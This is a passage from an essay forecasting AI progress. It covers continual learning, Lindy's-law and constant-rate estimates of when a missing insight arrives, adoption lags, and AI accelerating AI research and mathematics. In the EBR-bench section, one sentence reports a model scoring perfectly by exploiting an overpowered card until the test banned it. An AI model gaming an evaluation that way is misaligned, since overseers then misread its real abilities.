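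LeCun's idea is already public, and AMI Labs has reportedly raised $1 billion to pursue it. What it lacks is a convincing large trial.

### Long-term memory

A language model carries no information from one conversation to the next unless its developer adds a way to store it. Within a conversation, it can use only the text in its context window. When the text of a task no longer fits in the window, software usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction.

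Hassabis thinks that longer context windows won't be enough and that agents also need to consolidate what they learn and avoid forgetting it, according to 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026). Developers already give agents notebooks and searchable records. Other proposals store new knowledge in the network's parameters. Google Research's *The sleep framework* describes how language models could retain knowledge as they keep learning, and Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2025) suggests dynamic evaluation, in which a personal model keeps training on its user's text.

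Each row of the ARC-AGI-3 table compares the same model at the same level of effort, so the difference in scores comes from how the software manages the model's history and reasoning. At low effort, better management raised the score from 17.5% to 98%. Remembering the state of a long task therefore looks like a problem that engineering increments can solve.

Remembering facts is different from understanding them, though. Byrnes imagines giving someone from 30,000 BC a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and asking them to design a cheaper laser sensor. They would need to spend years learning what a laser is before the database became useful.

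### Continual learning

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists. Developers mostly stop updating the parameters of leading language models before release, so a model that struggles with a company's software on Monday has the same parameters on Tuesday.

Developers could simply keep training the model, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Replay reduces it by mixing old examples with the new ones. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks:

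*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + (λ/2) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i,old</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

Here *L*<sub>new</sub> is the loss on the new task, θ<sub>i</sub> is a parameter, *F*<sub>i</sub> measures its importance to the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.05λ to the loss if *F* is 10, but only 0.0005λ if *F* is 0.1.

*Continual Learning requires Rethinking Learning Architectures* objects that both methods protect old solutions but are slow to absorb new information. A third approach resets parts of the network to keep it able to learn, but this may erase what those parts had learned. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe proved in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD* that an optimal method for avoiding forgetting generally needs perfect memory of the past and must solve a problem with no known efficient algorithm. A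 good approximation may still be possible, and people also only approximate the optimum.

Much of the field's evidence is also of limited use for language models. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly tested methods on learning new categories one after another, and that these methods often fail on other tasks. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network.

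#### Why imitation may not be enough

Byrnes argues against the hope that a model could pick up the ability to learn by imitating people, who learn all the time. Suppose a transformer adjusts its parameters while watching another network learn an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. Developers then freeze those parameters and ask the transformer to carry on. Byrnes expects it to play about as well as anything it saw, but not to keep discovering better strategies as the original network would. To do that, it would have to reproduce millions of the other network's parameter updates without changing its own parameters.

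Byrnes gives a second example, closer to research. Developers remove all linear algebra from a language model's training text, then put a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to work through this whole chain every time it produced a token.

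The limit comes from the transformer's depth. While the model is producing a token, information only moves up through the layers. A transformer with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layers of sequential processing per token, however long the textbook is.

#### Notes, cost and practicality

One commenter replied that models can get around this limit by writing. Each token the model produces goes back in at the bottom layer, so 10,000 tokens allow up to a million sequential layers of processing. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own use, and build on that explanation later. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing useful explanations.

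However, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits from the top layer back to the bottom, far less than the thousands of numbers inside the network. Byrnes adds that the model's notes are equivalent to more textbook text, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a frozen model, its notes couldn't either. The commenter thinks a good enough explanation might exist, and that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra.

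Neither side claims that continual learning is impossible. Byrnes accepts that a perfect imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, and that a network with a huge internal memory could in principle copy another network's learning. But he thinks that no practical training process would find such a network, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the original learning algorithm.

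A more direct route is to change the parameters. Another commenter suggested letting models learn from long contexts for a few months, then adding their successful work to the next training run. This would not refute Byrnes, because the learning would come from the training program and not from imitation. He expects real continual learning to come from some explicit learning algorithm, but doubts that language models could get useful new concepts into their parameters by training on their own output. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (February 2026) trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of parameter changes, so each update takes less computation. Byrnes doesn't count that as real continual learning either.

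His argument about imitation also applies most directly to pretrained models. When a reader pointed out that leading models go through reinforcement learning too, he acknowledged that he had moved between several related claims. Rewarding a model for improving over a long task favors learning how to learn in a way that training it to imitate does not.

#### Results in late 2026

Epoch AI tests learning from practice with *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known board game. A model plays ten games and can keep notes, but only the better of its last two games counts. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience. Their scores were far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives.

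Three months later, the result had changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing models that play ten games with models that play only the two scored games. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI reported that Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, so the test now bans it.

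An outside audit criticized the July version for not getting the best performance out of the models. It also found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI says more capable models have since taken better notes. *EdgeBench*, which Doubao (2026) released in July, likewise found that agents improved during 12-hour tasks with regular feedback.

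These results support the commenter who defended notes, since the models improved without any change to their parameters. They don't refute Byrnes, because learning a board game requires far fewer new concepts than developing a science. The learners in his examples of real learning also keep improving with practice. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game trials in September because the extra games had little effect, but it has not reported trials of that length for the models that later showed the largest gains.

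### Missing ideas and missing trials

The table splits continual learning into two possible advances because the three criteria give different results for different solutions to the same problem. The novelty score works as it did for the twelve past advances. Generality here means the settings in which researchers have tried the proposals so far.

| Possible advance | Novelty | Generality so far | What seems to be missing |
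|---|---|---|---|
| Better notes and compaction | 0 | Games, long agent tasks | Engineering |
| Regular retraining on a model's own work | 0–1 | Successive versions of language models | Cheap retraining, a way to select useful experience |
| A new rule for updating parameters during use | 1–2 | Small networks, adding documents to language models | A convincing large trial, perhaps an idea |
| JEPA-style world models | 1–3 | Video, simple robot tasks | A convincing large trial, more data from actions |
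| Learning from far less data | Unknown | None | Probably an idea |

Most of the candidates have published proposals, which fits Alexander's view that laboratories already have ideas for new paradigms and will try them if scaling stops working. Continual learning also seems unlikely to be held back by neglect. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that a transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder places it at the centre of the company's research, although DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

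But a published proposal may fail at scale for reasons that no small experiment reveals. An idea described as "awaiting a large trial" may therefore not work, in which case a working idea still has to be found.

### Classifying an advance before it exists

Raters can classify RLHF by examining what it changed, but "continual learning" is only the name of a problem, so its classification will depend on the solution. If laboratories solve it by retraining models every night on well-chosen records, the solution will probably count as an increment. It will count as an insight if it requires a new principle for updating parameters.

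The solution may also be in an old paper whose importance nobody has recognized. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) trained networks related to linear attention to develop their own methods of learning without forgetting. The method worked on small image tasks, and the researchers said it needed scaling up. If a leading model uses it in 2028, raters will record a five-year lag and may find it obvious that the method had lacked computation. If nobody uses it, they will probably forget it. In 2026, raters can't tell which will happen, especially if breakthroughs tend to reuse old ideas.

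A problem can also disappear before anyone identifies the advance that solved it. ARC Prize thought that efficient exploration would continue to separate people from AI, and in July Epoch AI saw almost no learning from practice. Results from newer language models contradicted both within months. The developers have not disclosed which changes were responsible, so someone who had listed either gap as a missing insight would now have no advance to classify.

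Raters can still make useful predictions if they classify possible solutions instead of problems, and record their classifications before any solution succeeds. For continual learning, they could record now that nightly retraining would be an increment and a new update rule would be an insight. Nobody could then change a solution's classification to fit its lag after leading developers adopt it.

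## Estimating the wait for a missing idea and the time to its use

If AGI does need another insight, someone has to find it, and then developers have to adopt it. Forecasts often merge these two waits into one number, although they have different causes. A laboratory can speed up adoption by building software or buying chips, but nobody knows how to schedule the discovery.

In May 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that people who think AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, he gave the same chance within five years. Both estimates are for discovery. He argues in a parenthesis that adoption would be quick.

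### Lindy's law

Alexander gets his numbers by applying Lindy's law to the time since the last breakthrough. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on.

Let *a* be the number of years since that breakthrough and *T* the full length of the gap. Assume that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, so that the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds *t* more years if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which is the same as *a*/*T* being less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Therefore

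*P*(wait > *t*) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

The chance of discovery then reaches *q* after a time *t* = *aq*/(1 − *q*). The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so counting from it gives *a* = 9, and the chance reaches 25% after three years, 50% after nine and 75% after 27. Counting from the start of modern deep learning in 2010 gives *a* = 16, and the times become 5.3, 16 and 48 years.

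The distribution has a very long tail. With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than 50 years is 9/59, or 15%, and the average wait is infinite. This is why Alexander warns against halving the median to get the 25% point, which is a third of the median.

Laplace's rule of succession, a more familiar method than Lindy's law, gives almost the same forecast after nine years without a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the rule, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After *N* failures and no successes, the chance of success next year is 1/(*N* + 2). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1 + *m*) that the next *m* years also pass without success. After nine failures that is 10/(10 + *m*), so the median wait is ten years, compared with nine under Lindy's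 law.

The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance, because both start by assuming almost no knowledge of the problem. Epoch AI points out that Laplace's rule, applied at the founding of AI research in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten years.

### A constant rate of discovery

Lindy's law ignores every gap except the current one. An alternative is to estimate a fixed rate from the whole of Alexander's list of landmarks. If breakthroughs arrive at random with an average gap of μ years, then

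*P*(wait > *t*) = e<sup>−*t*/μ</sup>.

Alexander dates neural networks to the 1950s. Taking 1955 as the start, five more landmarks arrived in the 71 years to 2026, so the mean wait μ is about 14.2 years and the median wait is 14.2 × ln 2, or 9.8 years. That is close to the Lindy median of nine years. But after five more years without a breakthrough, the Lindy median would rise to 14 years, while the constant-rate median would stay at 9.8, apart from a small correction to the estimated rate. The constant-rate model gives only a 3% chance of waiting more than 50 years.

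Alexander says that the number of researchers in a field usually grows enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. This supports the constant-rate model better than Lindy's law, which he uses. He also expects discovery to go faster than Lindy's law predicts because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly, and he calls the law a useful upper bound on the wait. But it isn't an upper bound in the early years, since it reaches a 25% chance of discovery after three years, while the constant-rate model takes 4.1 years.

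Both models are very sensitive to the choice of landmarks.

| Model | Advances counted | Years to 25% | Years to 50% | Years to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | Transformer as the latest | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Lindy | Deep learning as the latest | 5.3 | 16 | 48 |
| Lindy | Reasoning models as the latest | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Constant rate | All six landmarks | 4.1 | 9.8 | 19.7 |
| Constant rate | All but RLHF and reasoning | 6.8 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
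| Constant rate | All six, plus backpropagation, convolutional networks and policy gradients | 2.6 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| Constant rate | Only those after 2010 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

The medians run from two years to more than 16, and every row uses a defensible list. Alexander's choice of the transformer is a judgement about size. A rater using the three novelty questions might instead call the transformer an increment and count RLHF and verifiable-reward training as the insights. The Lindy clock would then restart in 2024, when o1 appeared, or in 2022, when STaR appeared. Counting from 2022 gives a median of about four years.

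The short wait in the last row may also be misleading. Alexander's gaps shrink from 43 years to seven, five and two, which may be because discovery sped up or because people remember recent advances in more detail. His list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, a period that includes convolutional networks and policy-gradient methods.

Every estimate in the table is of the time to some idea as important as those on the list, but AGI may need a particular idea. RLHF and reasoning models were landmarks, yet neither gave language models a way to keep learning after release. If only one landmark in three were of the right kind, the constant-rate median for all six would rise from 9.8 years to about 30.

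The wait also depends on how many ideas are missing, and Hassabis has spoken of one or two breakthroughs. If AGI needed the next two landmarks rather than just the next one, the constant-rate model would give a 25% chance of having both within 13.7 years and a 50% chance within 23.8. The chance of an early arrival falls most, because two discoveries in quick succession are much less likely than one.

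### Counting insights and choosing trials

The Median Group, which has built an interactive model of AI timelines, measures progress by counting insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a system do more without using more resources. Its 2018 timeline of the insights behind AI goes back to China's Han dynasty.

In a simplified version of this approach, suppose researchers found *n* insights in *T* years and *k* are still missing. At the old rate, finding them takes *kT*/*n* years on average. With *k* = 1 and *T* = 70, a rater who counts 10 past insights gets seven years, and one who counts 30 gets 2.3. Counting increments as insights therefore shortens the estimate, unless the forecaster also adds the increments that AGI still needs to *k*.

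One could avoid counting insights by estimating the fraction *f* of the needed insights that researchers already have. If they found *n* insights in *T* years, then *n*(1 − *f*)/*f* are still missing, and at the same rate the expected wait is *T*(1 − *f*)/*f*. The count *n* cancels, but the wait depends heavily on *f*. When *T* is 70 years, the wait is about eight years if *f* is 90% and 70 years if *f* is 50%. Starting the clock 2,000 years ago with *f* at 90% gives a wait of 222 years, which is a good reason to use a recent rate.

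Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. In a 2021 forecast that Epoch AI explains, Tom Davidson estimated the chance of building AGI by 2036 under three definitions of a trial. His central estimate was 4% if a trial was one calendar year, 8% if it was a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers had done, and 15% if it was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because Davidson deliberately ignored how close existing systems were to AGI. But the nearly fourfold difference came from the choice of unit alone. If the rate of new ideas depends on computation or research effort, a calendar-year model fitted to a period when these grew more slowly will overstate the wait.

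### Adding the adoption lag

If adoption takes *L* years, an idea must arrive within *H* − *L* years for leading developers to use it within *H*. Under Lindy's law,

*P*(used within *H* years) = (*H* − *L*)/(*a* + *H* − *L*).

With *a* = 9 and a ten-year horizon, a two-year lag gives 8/17, or 47%, and a five-year lag gives 5/14, or 36%. The table also includes other assumptions about discovery and a seven-year lag, which is about as long as the lag for the mixture of experts.

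| Discovery model | No lag | Two years | Five years | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy, from the transformer | 53% | 47% | 36% | 25% |
| Lindy, from deep learning | 38% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
| Constant rate, all six landmarks | 51% | 43% | 30% | 19% |
| Constant rate, only those after 2010 | 85% | 78% | 61% | 43% |

Over ten years, the choice of landmarks can matter more than the lag. With a two-year lag, the two constant-rate models differ by 35 percentage points, while lengthening the lag from two years to five changes the first row by 11 points. Over five years, the lag matters much more. Lindy's law gives a 25% chance with a two-year lag and 0% with a five-year lag.

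The formula assumes that nobody has found the idea yet. Someone may have published it already, perhaps among the proposals for continual learning, in which case only the lag before its use remains. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a public proposal will work and reach leading models within ten years. If Lindy's law with a five-year lag applies to the other half of the cases, the total chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/14, or about 68%, compared with 36% if the idea still has to be found.

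A related problem with *a* is that Alexander's list contains only ideas that people have recognized as important. If the next great idea appeared in an obscure paper in 2024, the current gap has already ended, but the idea will not be on anyone's list for years. Using the full nine years and then adding the full lag would count part of the recognition delay twice.

#### Choosing a lag

To choose *L*, a forecaster can list what the idea needs and check whether leading developers already have it. In the sample of twelve advances, the eight with no known missing input had a median lag of about one year from first statement, and none took more than 2.4 years. The four with a missing input had a median lag of five years. Two years is therefore a cautious choice for an idea that needs nothing new, and five is reasonable for one that still needs a supporting algorithm or a new kind of software.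 Both could be too short, because the sample leaves out ideas that developers never adopted.

If the missing idea is a better way for models to keep notes, almost nothing else is needed to put it to use, and the lag could be months. The lag is harder to estimate for a new rule for updating parameters during use. Developers have the computation to try one, but no such rule yet works at scale, so nobody can list the supporting algorithms it would need. Five years seems the safer assumption for such a rule.

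Alexander would object that the past is a poor guide because most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up, which developers have already done. He argues that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it can quickly supply enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

Of the four slow advances in the sample, RLHF and verifiable-reward training first needed a better language model, which more computation could plausibly have supplied. The other two, the mixture of experts and linear attention, needed software and algorithms that more chips would not have produced.

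The four lags add up to 19.6 years. If more computation had removed the 2.2 years it took to get RLHF working on a language model and the whole 2.5-year lag for verifiable-reward training, it would have saved 4.7 years, or 24% of the total. If it had removed all of RLHF's lag, the share would be 40%. Even this generous count doesn't support the claim that existing computation removes most of the lag before a leading model uses an idea.

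Alexander's argument about the scale-up that follows first use is stronger. Existing data centres could shorten this scale-up considerably if the new paradigm runs well on chips chosen for transformers.

Alexander's condition that a laboratory be "willing to bet" can also lengthen the lag. He expects laboratories not to risk new paradigms while scaling language models still brings gains. If an idea appeared in 2028 and scaling stalled in 2032, the lag would be more than four years, even if developers already had everything they needed to use the idea in 2028.

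### How much work follows a new paradigm

Byrnes expects the time after a breakthrough to be very short for a different reason, which is that he thinks the next paradigm will resemble the human brain's learning algorithm. Once it does anything impressive that language models cannot do, he expects it to need only zero to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimates that this will take between zero and two calendar years.

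Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a largely uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. Humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same brain design, although evolution had not shaped it for any of these. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not found and language models lack. A system with that core would learn new fields by itself, so developers would not need a separate project for each one.

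He also expects the algorithm to need very little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Experiments would be cheap and quick, and tens of thousands of groups could run them.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes finds weak support for this in the history of language models, because he estimates that the core learning algorithm improved fairly little after the transformer. Better training data also helped, but he thinks that matters little for his forecast, because the new paradigm would not depend on human data for its abilities.

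Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people would build a weaker version of the paradigm before the complete one. They might combine it with language models, and the combination could continue existing trends. He expects someone to use an early, inefficient version on a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

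Greenblatt also disputes that a simple core implies quick development. He argues that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but reaching today's models took years of research. Another commenter added that evolution works by small changes that must each be useful, so the brain's algorithm should also divide into useful pieces. A third replied that this may not help people who copy the finished design, because someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

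Much of the disagreement concerns AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing itself. Byrnes uses it as an analogy to argue that reaching the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and going far beyond that takes little more. Greenblatt answers with estimates from Go, where each tenfold increase in computation raised the program's strength by perhaps two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled human to far above the best one would then take about 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects closer to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, the full gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

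Greenblatt's reply that weaker versions would come first is persuasive, since weaker versions preceded nearly every advance in the sample. Byrnes can answer that few people will notice the weaker versions, because language models will already be better at anything those versions can do. He also thinks the other useful parts of the brain's design are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people who build them.

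Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about the lag than they seem to. Greenblatt expects a transition of roughly six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years overlaps with that. But Byrnes counts from when the paradigm first becomes impressive, which may be long after the idea is first stated, so his estimate covers only the last stage of the wait. If a researcher publishes the core idea in 2027 and it first outdoes language models at something in 2035, the lag from first statement is at least eight years, even if superintelligence follows within weeks.

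### Whether computation reveals ideas

The estimates so far treat discovery as independent of scale. Forethought argues that larger training runs make some ideas easier to find. If a method's advantage grows with computation, it is easier to see in a larger experiment, even with bad settings or faulty code. If nobody had invented the transformer, a badly built one would still stand out today, because it might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

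Larger training runs would also make some ideas useful that had no value before. Forethought pictures a series of pools of ideas, each worth exploring only above a certain amount of computation. Researchers would then find ideas faster as training runs grew, and ideas that had failed in small tests might succeed.

In an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. If computation had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, efficiency would have grown 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, so there would have been little measured progress afterward.

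This supports the claim about gains better than the claim about discovery, because the same idea can produce larger gains at larger scale even if no one finds new ideas faster. The Chinchilla correction is better evidence for discovery, since researchers found it soon after the old rule's error became expensive. But it was an increment by the novelty questions, and no comparable case shows that larger training runs exposed a conceptual insight.

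Forethought is also cautious about predicting what would happen if computation stopped growing. The slower historical rate suggests that discovery would slow down. But if each scale of computation has its own pool of ideas, the pool available when growth stopped could be much richer than past ones, and the historical rate would be a poor guide to the pace of discovery after that.

### AI that does the research

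The strongest reason to expect shorter waits is that AI now does some of the research. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing, training computation and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

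The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts it at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must help researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total if the two had been contributing equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms had been contributing twice as much as computation.

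Finding better algorithms takes labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiments). Tripling the rate with the same experiments then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she estimates that labour had to become four to nine times more productive at the start. She raises the estimate to about ten times today, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

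#### Increments or insights

None of this shows that AI finds conceptual insights faster. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and a laboratory could double that progress by producing more increments. Similarly, a comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR says that AI helps a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. Another comment notes that if half of a researcher's time goes into non-coding work that more code can't replace, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output.

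Recent mathematics is better evidence that AI can have ideas. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 23 November 2026) gives a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without using randomness. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this had been a huge open problem for decades. A randomized method already ran in linear time, and the best earlier method without randomness was slower only by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below five for any network anyone could build.

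Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that AI had generated the main ideas behind their result entirely, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, then checked, simplified and clarified the result. This counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research tools like code editors and search engines.

A result on colouring the plane is closer to a change of principle. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours were not enough. OpenAI's proof that five are not enough shows that any valid five-colouring would imply one with an extra regularity property, and that no such regular colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings before, but using them to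 rule out all colourings was new. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had expected the proof to rest on a clever search for a larger network. Gasarch calls it a clear case in which search had reached its limits and the problem needed a new approach.

So AI can supply new approaches as well as finish old ones. But in both cases people had stated the problem exactly, and a proof settles whether the answer is right. The goal of learning continually, as people do, is not stated exactly, and part of the missing insight may be how to define it. Testing a proposed learning method also requires training runs, perhaps very large ones. In Cotra's model, ten times as much labour with the same experiments speeds up discovery by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A proof needs no such experiments, so mathematics could benefit more from the added labour.

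The distinction changes the forecast considerably. If AI doubles the rate of discovery from now on, each future year counts twice in Lindy's formula, and the chance of waiting more than *t* years becomes *a*/(*a* + 2*t*). The table uses *a* = 9, a ten-year horizon and a normal lag of five years.

| What AI makes twice as fast | Chance of use within ten years |
|---|---|
| Neither discovery nor adoption | 36% |
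| Adoption only | 45% |
| Discovery only | 53% |
| Both | 63% |

The chance rises by nine percentage points if AI speeds up only the engineering, and by 27 if it also speeds up insights. An optimist could argue for a factor larger than two, and a sceptic could point out that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 with a broader set of models.

#### Which parts of the lag would shrink

The case is stronger for faster adoption than for faster insights, because much of the work between past ideas and their use was well specified. For example, the parallel algorithm for linear attention and the compiler for mixtures of experts had to leave the model's results unchanged, which a program can check. METR found acceleration on such tasks.

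AI will shorten other parts of a lag less. Designing a new chip takes two to three years by Hooker's estimate, which predates recent AI, and a training run can go only as fast as the hardware allows. Suppose a five-year lag consists of three years of work on software and supporting algorithms, one year of waiting for chips and one year of large trials. If AI makes that work ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, the lag falls to 2.3 years, and speeding up the work further could not bring it below two.

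AI may also lengthen some lags by producing more ideas than developers can examine. The training frameworks in Pan's study added no more new methods per quarter as the number of papers grew. If AI adds many more proposals, a good one could wait longer before anyone tries it. AI systems could screen the proposals, but each serious test would use computation that laboratories need for other experiments.
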